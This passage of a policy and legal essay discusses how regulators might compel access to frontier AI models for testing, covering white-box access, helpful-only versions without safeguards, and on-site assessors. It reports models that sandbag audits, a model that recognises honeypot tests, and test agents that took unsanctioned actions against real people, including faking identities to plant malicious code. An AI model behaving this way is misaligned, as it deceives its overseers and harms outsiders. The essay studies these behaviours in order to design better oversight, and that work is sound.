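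Developers can overgeneralise too. When Google lobbied the EU over the draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Neither this claim nor its opposite can be assessed without knowing what the auditor wants to find out.

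### Five things an agency should show

The existing standards give little help. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, asks for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Charnock and colleagues point out that neither AEF-1 nor the EU's Code of Practice describes concretely when a particular method is necessary. An agency could fill the gap by answering five questions in writing:

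1. What does the test need to find out?
2. Which query tests has the agency already run, on which version of the model, how many times, and with what results?
3. What specific reason is there to distrust those results?
4. What evidence is there that a named method, using the next level of access, would resolve the doubt?
5. Why would nothing narrower do, including better queries, more time or the developer's own records?

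No statute contains this list. It mostly turns the EU requirement that a milder measure be equally effective into questions a technical witness can answer. An American agency might not have to answer them, but doing so would probably help it choose better tests.

The agency's reason for distrusting a clean result needs the most care, because such a result is only as reassuring as the test's chance of catching the problem. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding a dangerous ability. If its query tests would catch a hidden ability four times in five, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. If they would catch it only one time in five, a clean result lowers it to about 8% ((0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9)), and the agency has learned little. (Both figures assume that the tests never flag a model with no hidden ability.) The agency has to explain why its own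 tests are closer to the second case.

Even when queries are inconclusive, deeper access may not solve the problem. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 through an API before release, running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks in the hope of quickly setting an upper bound on its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR couldn't set the bound. An agency in that position would have a clear question and good reason to distrust its query results. But METR wrote that it needed more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone, and reading the model's activations wouldn't have supplied them. Anthropic also shared a little extra evidence, which supported METR's view that the model was a roughly on-trend advance. Harder tasks and the developer's evidence are both narrower than white-box access, so a demand for white-box access should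 fail in such a case.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been a much better case for demanding more than query access. It often remarked that the honeypot prompts looked like tests, which was a specific reason to distrust its perfect score, and anyone with query access could have read those remarks. Suppressing that recognition is a specific method that can't be carried out through queries, and Anthropic's experiment is evidence that it can change the result. This would still justify only permission to read and alter activations on Anthropic's machines for those prompts.

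### Auditors with more access still made mistakes

The best evidence on what each kind of access adds comes from the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues. One team prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed on some tests. The other three were harmless, though some had odd habits such as switching languages. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging. It had the weights of all five from the start, but the rules allowed only queries and probes for the first 160 person-hours. For another 80, it could also train the models.

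An audit by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective, inspired Taylor and colleagues' design. Their version adds harmless models built to look suspicious, so it better tests whether auditors wrongly flag harmless ones.

The auditors gave each model a percentage for how likely it was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Suspicion after queries and probes | Suspicion after training was allowed |
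|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Someone who called all five harmless without running any tests would have got three right.

After the first phase, the auditors wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Training let them correct that mistake, but they also became less suspicious of Oak, which they had been right to suspect. They had run out of time to train Oak on a correct example of the hacking task. Taylor and colleagues later found that doing so would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to convince the team.

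| Method | Result on the two sandbagging models | Result on harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious in Cedar; repeated tool failures in Oak, but a harmless model had similar ones | Frequent false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Cedar improved less than some harmless models; Oak gained 8 points on hacking | Gains as large or larger, sometimes from irrelevant prompts |
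| Deception probes | Clearly raised scores for Cedar; nothing useful for Oak | False alarms, some of them set off by harmless habits |
| Training on one correct example of the test | Brought out the full ability of both, but the team caught only Cedar in time | Gains of 10 points or more in some cases |

In the first phase, the probes pointed to Cedar, but the auditors didn't trust the results. They had tried to validate the probes but still weren't sure what the probes had learned to detect, so they relied on prompting, which misled them. Giving an agency access to activations achieves little if it has no way to decide when to trust a reading.

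The auditors also misjudged Yew. It was a copy of the small, trusted model they used for comparison, but with extra layers that did nothing. The layers made it look like a larger model, so the auditors expected more of it and mistook its ordinary errors for sandbagging.

An agency that asked for "white-box access, to rule out sandbagging" might therefore get a probe it doesn't trust and more false alarms. It would do better to ask to train the model, alongside a control, on one correct example of the hacking task. Taylor and colleagues found this kind of training more effective than anything else the auditors tried, and it needs only fine-tuning access. The agency would have to specify the method, because training the models to stop refusing had no effect on either sandbagging model.

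Training on a correct example always removed the underperformance, even when it didn't reveal whether a model had been sandbagging. False alarms matter a great deal if an agency wants to accuse a model of sandbagging, but much less if it only wants to know the most the model can do. Most decisions about releasing a model depend on what it can do, so an agency can often avoid the harder question of whether the model was sandbagging.

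The experiment had only one team of auditors and ten models, counting the practice round, which is too few to estimate how often any method works. The scoring rules rewarded confident answers, so the percentages are probably exaggerated. The designers also trained the sandbagging models directly to underperform, so the models' written reasoning contained no plan for the auditors to find. A model that reasoned about its strategy might be easier to catch, or it might adapt and be harder to catch.

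In the practice round, which used cruder models, query methods did fairly well. The auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models, had moderate suspicions about the other, and accused none of the harmless ones. An agency could tell a court that queries failed against the better-disguised models and explain why the model in dispute might be one of those, but it would be wrong to say that queries can't detect sandbagging.

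### What a developer's records can reveal

The developer's records are probably the narrower option that agencies are most likely to overlook. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models but kept some material in a private version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on the private version.

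The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

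Reading the withheld text changed the assessors' view of the safeguards but not their overall conclusion, and it required no access to a model. The new reasoning also matters for later demands. If the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, it has to be assessed again for each more capable model, which gives an agency a specific reason to want a thorough test of what the next one can do.

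METR had much more information for its second review, which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic told the public that the work was going significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

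The evaluators were still uncertain after seeing the private evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly.

Records can also expose weak reasoning. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report, from February, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had only the report's evidence, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

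A request for records may even reveal things the developer didn't know. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found the three break-ins it disclosed in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering transcripts for METR in August came across a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

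An agency should therefore read the developer's records before it claims that it needs white-box access. It should ask for both the unredacted and public versions so that it can see what the developer left out of the public one. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). But records only cover what somebody has already tested or logged, so they can't show how fine-tuning on a dangerous task would change the model if the developer never tried it.

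### Is the requirement circular?

The obvious objection is that this is circular, because an agency must show that a model is hiding an ability before it can look inside, but can't show that without looking inside. If that were right, a developer with a well-disguised model could refuse deeper access forever.

To show that query access is not enough, the agency needs a reason to doubt the query results, not proof of a hidden ability. Similarly, police need grounds for a search warrant but don't have to prove what is in the house. The agency's reason can come from the model's written reasoning, an odd pattern of scores, an incident, a whistleblower or the developer's records, none of which requires access to the model's internals.

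The agency can also check its method without access to the disputed model. It can train an open-weight model of similar ability to underperform, then see whether its query tests detect this. If they don't, but fine-tuning on one example restores the ability, the agency has shown that its query tests can miss an ability that fine-tuning can reveal. The developer can reply that its own model is different, but it would then have to explain how, and it holds most of the evidence.

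Cedar is the difficult case. The auditors found no suspicious behaviour in its transcripts and rated it the safest of the five models, although it was concealing the most. A law that required some sign of concealment in the model itself would have protected Cedar, so the objection does succeed against a rule that strict.

For the gravest dangers, such as help with biological weapons, an agency should only have to show that its query tests would miss a realistic kind of concealment, even if the model has given no sign of it. The agency would still have to test its own methods on a comparable model, rather than just cite Casper and colleagues. The developer should be able to respond with its own evidence, such as fine-tuning results with a proper control. If the developer refuses to disclose what it has, the agency can reasonably count that against it.

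Some questions about AI models have no proven method for answering them at any level of access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants outside investigators to behave more like scientists, forming hypotheses and looking for new kinds of evidence, and less like auditors checking a company's claims.

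That is a problem for an agency that has to show in advance that a method will work. If courts required strong evidence, no agency could compel access for the research that might produce it, but if they required none, an agency could justify any search by calling it research. A reasonable compromise would allow short exploratory access on the developer's own systems, provided the agency first states its hypothesis and what results would count against it. Cotra's case for publishing evidence applies here too. If the agency publishes its methods and results, including failures, as far as security allows, other scientists can judge whether its next demand is better supported.

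### Risk-based and suspicion-based triggers

A law can allow deeper access only when something looks wrong with a particular model, or for every model that meets some measure of risk. Charnock and colleagues come closer to the second approach. They suggest that query access might suit minor updates and low-risk models, and grey-box access a significant jump in capabilities. White-box access might suit a step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. They offer this as guidance for voluntary testing, not as a legal rule.

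Taylor and colleagues' results show how a trigger based on suspicion can go wrong. Suppose the law had allowed deeper access whenever auditors were at least 75% sure that a model was sandbagging. After the first phase, the auditors could have demanded it for four of the five models, three of them harmless, but not for Cedar. A risk-based rule would have cost more, but it would have covered all five models if they had met its threshold.

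An agency's suspicion also depends on evidence that the developer largely controls, so a company that keeps few records and runs few tests gives the agency less reason for suspicion. Article 92's compliance ground avoids some of this problem because it lets the Commission act when the information it has gathered is insufficient.

Risk-based triggers can fail because a model that hides its abilities may also hide the jump in capability that was supposed to trigger closer inspection. A law should therefore use measures that are harder for the model to influence, such as the amount of computation used in training. Scores on ordinary skills, such as programming, may also help, since the developer wants its model to do well on them. Charnock and colleagues' suggestion about release decisions is useful too, because it depends on the stakes of the test rather than the score.

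A risk-based rule burdens even developers whose models have no problems. In return, developers know what to expect and can build a suitable interface in advance, and a demand for access doesn't imply an accusation. The burden would be easier to defend if the rule automatically granted only limited access, such as reading the raw chain of thought and fine-tuning the model on a few examples of the dangerous task, all on the developer's systems. Open-ended work on the model's internals would still require a specific reason and a named method.

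## Demanding a model version without safeguards

An agency that wants to test the limits of a model's capabilities may ask for a version with its refusal training omitted or reversed and its filters off. Developers often call this a "helpful-only" version because it tries to help with any request. They often give government testers something close to it by agreement. It is much less clear whether a government could compel a developer to provide one, especially if the developer has never made one.

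### Why testers want it

Refusals can make a capable model look weak. Suppose a model could correctly answer 60 of 100 questions about growing pathogens but refuses 70 of the 100. If the refusals are spread evenly across the questions it could answer and those it couldn't, it scores 18. The tester can't fix this by leaving refused questions out of the score, because a model tends to refuse the most dangerous questions, which are the ones the agency cares about. Charnock and colleagues warn that the guardrails on a released product can "obscure true capability ceilings".

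The abilities that a model's refusals hide matter even if the refusals work today, because someone may find a jailbreak or steal the weights. Developers also loosen safeguards themselves. ITPro reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards and is available only to approved partners. A developer that lets private companies use such a version will find it awkward to argue that the same access is too dangerous for a government tester.

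Testing a version without safeguards can't replace testing the released model. It also provides poor evidence of how the released model behaves in ordinary use, because the training that removes refusals may change other behavior.

### Four different demands

"A version without safeguards" can mean at least four things, and a developer could reasonably accept one and fight another.

| Demand | What the developer has to do | What may still hide ability | What the developer can object to |
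|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the filters | Change the settings on the testers' account | Refusal training | Very little, if testers are screened |
| Provide an existing helpful-only version | Open an account on it | Differences from the released model | Misuse by anyone who gets into the account |
| Let testers fine-tune | Open a training interface and stop screening the data | Poor examples or too little training | Testers learn what removes refusals |
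| Build a version that doesn't exist | Assign engineers, data and computing power | Damage from clumsy training | Having to do the work at all |

Developers often make the helpful-only version before the last rounds of training, so it may be less capable than the released model. Testers can check by running both on harmless tasks. If the helpful-only version does noticeably worse at ordinary biology, its low score on dangerous biology is weak evidence that the released model lacks dangerous capabilities.

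Fine-tuning can draw out hidden abilities as well as remove refusals, but the agency does most of the work, whereas the developer does the work of building a version without safeguards. That work may be modest, because a short round of training can undo refusals, but doing it without making the model less competent takes more care. The burdens don't always rise in the order of the table. For example, a developer with no fine-tuning interface might find it easier to make the version itself than to build an interface for outsiders.

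### What developers already provide

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* stated in May 2026 that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remain unreleased. Its agreements support testing in classified environments, and they include the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which CAISI has since renegotiated, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

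NIST doesn't say which developer supplied what, and "reduced or removed safeguards" could describe either of the first two demands. The published tests mostly involve the first. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, they disabled the American models' system-level safeguards to reduce refusals and measure the models' maximum capabilities. The two best closed models took over a simulated network, The Last Ones, in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The agencies published no scores with the safeguards on, so outsiders can't tell how much the safeguards would have lowered the results.

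Testing Kimi K3 didn't require a version without safeguards, because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the simulated network. An agency should try the ordinary model first, since it needs a special version only if the ordinary one refuses.

The clearest case of a private evaluator testing a model without safeguards is SecureBio's work with OpenAI on an altered gpt-oss, though those tests covered extra biology training as well as the removal of refusals.

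Developers also benefit from giving testers access. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is meant partly to help developers strengthen their systems. A company may willingly give access to a test version to people who will report its weaknesses privately, but still resist a law that requires it to do so.

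### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The Code's main provision on these versions is in Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign the Code must give evaluation teams adequate access, including, "as appropriate", to the versions "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". The appendix gives a helpful-only version, "if it exists", as an example. Appendix 3.5 extends this access to independent outside evaluators.

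Because "fewest" is relative, a developer can satisfy the clause by providing its least protected version, even if that version still refuses some requests. The phrase "if it exists" means that Appendix 3.4 doesn't require anyone to make a helpful-only version. The developer may also consider the security risks of deeper access when it decides what is adequate.

Other parts of the Code, though, make it hard for a developer to have no version without safeguards. Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people who might realistically misuse it, and names fine-tuning as one method. Appendix 3.3 requires tests of the safeguards under attack, including attacks by fine-tuning. If a realistic attacker could train the model to stop refusing, a signatory has to do the same, which would normally leave it with a version that doesn't refuse. A signatory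 that claims never to have had one should expect to be asked how it met Appendix 3.2. It might have a good answer, such as that customers can't fine-tune the model and its security would keep a thief from getting the weights.

### Does Article 92 reach a version nobody has made?

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission "access" to a model, but neither it nor the implementing regulation mentions versions without safeguards. A demand to switch off filters is the easiest to justify, because a filter is a technical constraint on access and can plainly impede a test of ability. A demand for an existing helpful-only version is nearly as easy to justify if the provider's own staff use it, since the regulation lets the Commission demand the same access as employees. The provider could still argue that such a version, if it branched off early in training, isn't the model under evaluation.

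The European Commission has a respectable argument that it can also require a provider to make a new version. Its regulation obliges providers to remove constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation. Refusal training impedes a test of ability just as a filter does, and the text doesn't limit constraints to those outside the weights. The employee clause doesn't cap what the Commission can demand either. And if the duty covered only existing versions, a provider could escape it by never making a version without safeguards, or by deleting the one it had.

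The provider's argument is that "access" covers only what already exists. Article 2(4) of the regulation entitles the Commission to "all the elements" of the model that are necessary for its objectives, and a version that nobody has trained isn't one of them. Employees have no access to such a version either, and the employee clause compares permissions without mentioning work that employees could be told to do. A refusal is also part of how the model behaves, whereas "constraints" more naturally describes limits on the testers, such as a cap on queries. Uuk had asked the Commission to name safeguard-free versions in the regulation, and the final text doesn't. The provider can add that a company that could lose 3% of its turnover is entitled to a clearer instruction.

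The provider has the stronger argument, but winning it may not help much. Engineers at a frontier developer can retrain its models, so the employee clause fairly clearly supports a demand that the Commission's testers be able to do the same on the provider's machines. The testers could then remove the refusals themselves. The duty not to impede the evaluation would probably require the provider to share the settings and documentation they need. Finding people who can do the training well would be difficult for an office with 40 safety staff, though the Commission can appoint outside experts.

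A more practical worry is that a provider could delete its helpful-only version. The Commission can ask in its first information request whether such a version exists and who uses it. A provider that deleted the version after receiving that question would have to explain why.

### What US courts have decided about compelled technical help

Without a statute on model testing, a US agency that wanted to compel a developer's engineers to help would probably turn to the All Writs Act. This 1789 law lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". Three disputes show how much help a court might order under it.

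| Dispute | What the government wanted | What the company would have to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977) | The numbers dialled from two telephones | Lend spare lines and give minor help, for payment | The Supreme Court upheld the order, 5–4 |
| Apple in Brooklyn (2016) | Data from a drug suspect's locked iPhone | Use an extraction method it already had | A magistrate judge refused; the government dropped its appeal |
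| Apple in San Bernardino (2016) | A way past the passcode on a dead attacker's iPhone | Write new software | A magistrate judge issued an order, then withdrew it before ruling on Apple's objections |

In *New York Telephone*, the FBI was investigating illegal gambling and had a court order for pen registers, devices that record dialled numbers. The Supreme Court gave several reasons for making the phone company help. The suspects were using the company's lines, and it was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public. It also used pen registers in its own work, for example to check bills. Helping took little effort, the FBI would pay, and investigators had no other way to carry out the surveillance. The Court added that judges may not impose "unreasonable burdens" on third parties, but it didn't have to define that limit.

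The Brooklyn case involved an older iPhone from which Apple could extract data without writing new software. Apple had helped with about 70 such phones before. Magistrate Judge James Orenstein still refused the order in February 2016. He reasoned that Congress had considered requiring this kind of help but hadn't done so, and that a court shouldn't use a general law from 1789 to require it instead. He also found that the *New York Telephone* factors favoured Apple. The government asked a higher judge to review the decision, but withdrew its request in April after someone provided the passcode.

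The San Bernardino order went further. The attackers had killed 14 people, and the FBI wanted to guess the passcode on a phone that might erase itself after ten wrong attempts. Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help with software that would disable the erasure and the delays between guesses. The software would work only on that phone, and Apple could keep both at its premises while the FBI sent guesses remotely. Apple estimated that six to ten people would need two to four weeks to write the software. In March, the day before the hearing, the government said an outside party had shown it another way in. The FBI got into the phone, and the judge vacated the order.

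In *New York Telephone*, the Supreme Court approved an order for minor, paid help using equipment the company already had. No appeals court ruled in either iPhone dispute, and it remains unsettled whether a judge can make a company write new software to defeat its own protections. Switching off filters resembles the help ordered in *New York Telephone*, since a developer can do it in minutes and does it for its own tests. Providing an existing helpful-only version is closer to the Brooklyn iPhone request, and building one is closer to the San Bernardino request.

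A developer is also more closely connected to the investigation than Apple was, because the government would be investigating the developer's own model rather than a customer's phone. That would help the government. But a court can use the All Writs Act only to support a case already before it, such as one involving a search warrant. An agency that suspects no crime and has no other power to test the model would have no such case. The Act is therefore a poor basis for routine safety testing, whichever judge was right in 2016.

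### Is compelled code compelled speech?

Apple also argued that the San Bernardino order violated the First Amendment, because computer code is speech and the government can't normally force anyone to speak. The government replied that Apple would be writing functional software that no outsider would read. Judge Pym never ruled on the First Amendment question, and Judge Orenstein didn't need to.

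Courts have treated code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban was aimed at what the program did. Both cases concerned people who wanted to publish code, and neither decided whether the government can order someone to write it.

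A developer could make a better version of Apple's argument by saying that refusals express the company's judgement about what its product should help with, and that an order to remove them would make its staff produce something they find abhorrent. It could cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado couldn't force a designer to create wedding websites that conflicted with the designer's beliefs.

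The comparison is weak for a private test, though. The designer's websites would have been public, whereas a test version would answer a few officials in secret, and nobody would take its answers for the developer's views. The public product would go on refusing. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court upheld a law that in effect made law schools admit military recruiters, because it regulated the schools' conduct rather than their speech. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they were, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI.

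The claim is very weak against an order to change a filter setting, and strongest when the developer's employees have to write hundreds of example answers about weapons to use as training data. An agency can avoid most of the problem by supplying the examples and running the training itself, which also reduces the burden on the developer.

### What an explicit statute would change

If Congress passed a law requiring developers to provide or build such a version, the government would hardly need the All Writs Act. Orenstein's main objection, that Congress hadn't authorised the order, would no longer apply. One precedent for requiring a company to build something is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, which requires telephone carriers to design their networks so that officials with legal authority can intercept calls. Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for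 the changes.

The current proposals don't explicitly require developers to build a version without safeguards. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill lists code, weights, training data and other things a developer already has. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave assessors access to "personnel", but that most naturally means interviewing engineers, not assigning them work. A developer could comply with either text and still refuse to build a new version.

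A statute wouldn't remove the First Amendment claim, because Congress can't override the Constitution. But a court would probably see such a law as regulating what a product does, and apply the intermediate review used in *Corley*. The government would then have to show that the law served a substantial interest and didn't burden much more speech than necessary. A law that made officials try existing versions first would be easier to defend.

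### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about use

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, clashed with Anthropic in 2026 over limits on Claude. The department already had the model and wanted permission to use it more freely, rather than access to an unrestricted model. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

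Those limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude. The government version, Claude Gov, had a monitoring tool that scored prompts for risk, but the tool couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't read the scores.

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide its services without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The government carried out the first threat, so no court had to decide whether the Act can compel a company to supply a less restricted model.

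Two courts have since reached different results under different procurement laws. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mainly for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it due process. The First Amendment ruling gives little help to a developer resisting a test, because it concerns punishment for criticism, not compelled code. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found that Hegseth had stayed within the limits of the Supply Chain Security Act and the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

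On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

The dispute gives developers a reason to worry about test versions. A hacking model that never refuses is useful to militaries as well as safety testers, and a developer may fear that a version supplied for testing will be put to military use. Governments can ease much of that fear by limiting their demand to a version for named tests run by named people.

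### Theft, misuse and narrower terms

A thief who stole a model's ordinary weights could train the refusals away fairly cheaply, so stealing a version without safeguards would mainly save time. The more distinctive risk of such a version is misuse through an account, which requires no theft of weights and no skill at training. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. An intruder who stole an honest evaluator's password could do the same.

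A test can cause harm even if nobody involved is malicious. AISI found that in 122 runs of its hacking exercise, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber filters disabled, took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to win approval for it. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

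AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that access and the disabled filters. The results don't show how many of the actions the filters would have prevented, but they do show that keeping the weights on the developer's servers isn't enough if the agent can reach the internet from the test. The terms should therefore cut off or tightly restrict the agent's connection.

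The agency should remove only the safeguards that would interfere with its test. A hacking test may require disabling the cyber filters, but it doesn't justify disabling those for biological weapons. If the developer already has a suitable version, such as a helpful-only model, the agency should use it before asking the developer to train a new one. This avoids creating another hazardous model and weakens any complaint from the developer about being forced to do extra work.

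The version should stay on the developer's systems, and named testers should have access until a fixed date. The Code's rules for protecting unreleased weights are a useful minimum: a register of every stored copy, encryption in storage and transit, and decryption only into temporary memory. The register makes deletion easier to check, because the developer can show that it removed each listed copy.

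Deletion makes the test harder to repeat. If the agency created the version by fine-tuning, one compromise is to train a small add-on file and leave the main weights unchanged. The developer can then delete the combined model and store the add-on, which is useless without the main weights, separately and encrypted for as long as the agency may need to check its results. If the developer made a helpful-only version for its own research, the agency can fairly require the developer to close the testers' accounts but has little reason to demand that it delete the version.

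## Testing on the developer's premises or in a secure enclave

Testing a model on the developer's machines keeps the weights secret but may expose the government's test questions to the developer. The questions stay secret if the developer hands over the weights instead. The government also can't be sure that the developer isn't copying its questions or running a safer model during the test, and the developer can't be sure that the testers aren't stealing its model.

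Agencies have good reason to worry that their test questions will leak into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence that about half had been trained on leaked test questions. This can happen by accident, when prompts that a developer has logged end up in a later training run. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a readable copy of frontier weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

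### Four ways to host a test

| Arrangement | How testers work | What they can't see or take | What the developer can see | What the agency takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended interface | Remotely, through an API with extra functions | The weights, and any internals the interface leaves out | Questions and answers, unless it switches off its logs | Which model is answering, and that the logs are off |
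| Supervised room | On locked-down machines at the developer's offices | They may see every internal value but can't take files away | Who is there, and potentially everything they run | The same |
| Resident assessors | For weeks or months, with company accounts and equipment | Anything outside their agreed scope | Most of their work | That the records and staff give a full picture |
| Secure enclave | Remotely, after both sides load encrypted files into protected hardware | The weights | That a test ran, and any results the two sides agree to share | The chip makers, and any code it couldn't inspect |

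METR used an extended interface to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave it API access to the finished model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards) and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up its coding agent. Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the test. An agency using a legal power shouldn't have to accept that condition.

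In a supervised room, a developer can safely offer more powerful tools because it controls what testers take out of the room. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use on-site review rooms and escorts. The arrangement takes up the developer's time, and they suggest appointing one employee to coordinate the visit. The main problem for the agency is that its questions still run on the developer's machines. An encrypted drive protects the questions in transit, but a machine has to decrypt them before the model can answer.

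In March 2025 Tlaie and Farrell called on-site testing "the preferred but currently unfeasible format". By the end of 2026, two leading developers had let outside assessors work inside their companies.

### Resident assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it can't publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious people or competitors, so it shows the evidence to METR, which publishes its conclusions.

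Anthropic can't veto those reports, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to redact some sensitive findings. The public may then see METR's conclusions without the evidence for them. Brinsa made this complaint about METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. A government that placed its own staff inside a company could at least read the unredacted version.

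OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot it announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

- Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months. They are examining whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
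- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- Transluce is spending six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire is analysing the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

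Depending on the evaluation, assessors in OpenAI's pilot get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise, and thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That criticism seems fair. Goodfire's findings may make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator shouldn't count them as an independent check.

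Apollo's publication terms are the most useful for anyone drafting a demand for access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

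The terms on conversations with staff are weaker. Apollo can't publish information from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction could significantly limit Apollo, because one of the main reasons to put assessors on site is that employees tell them things that aren't in the documents. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

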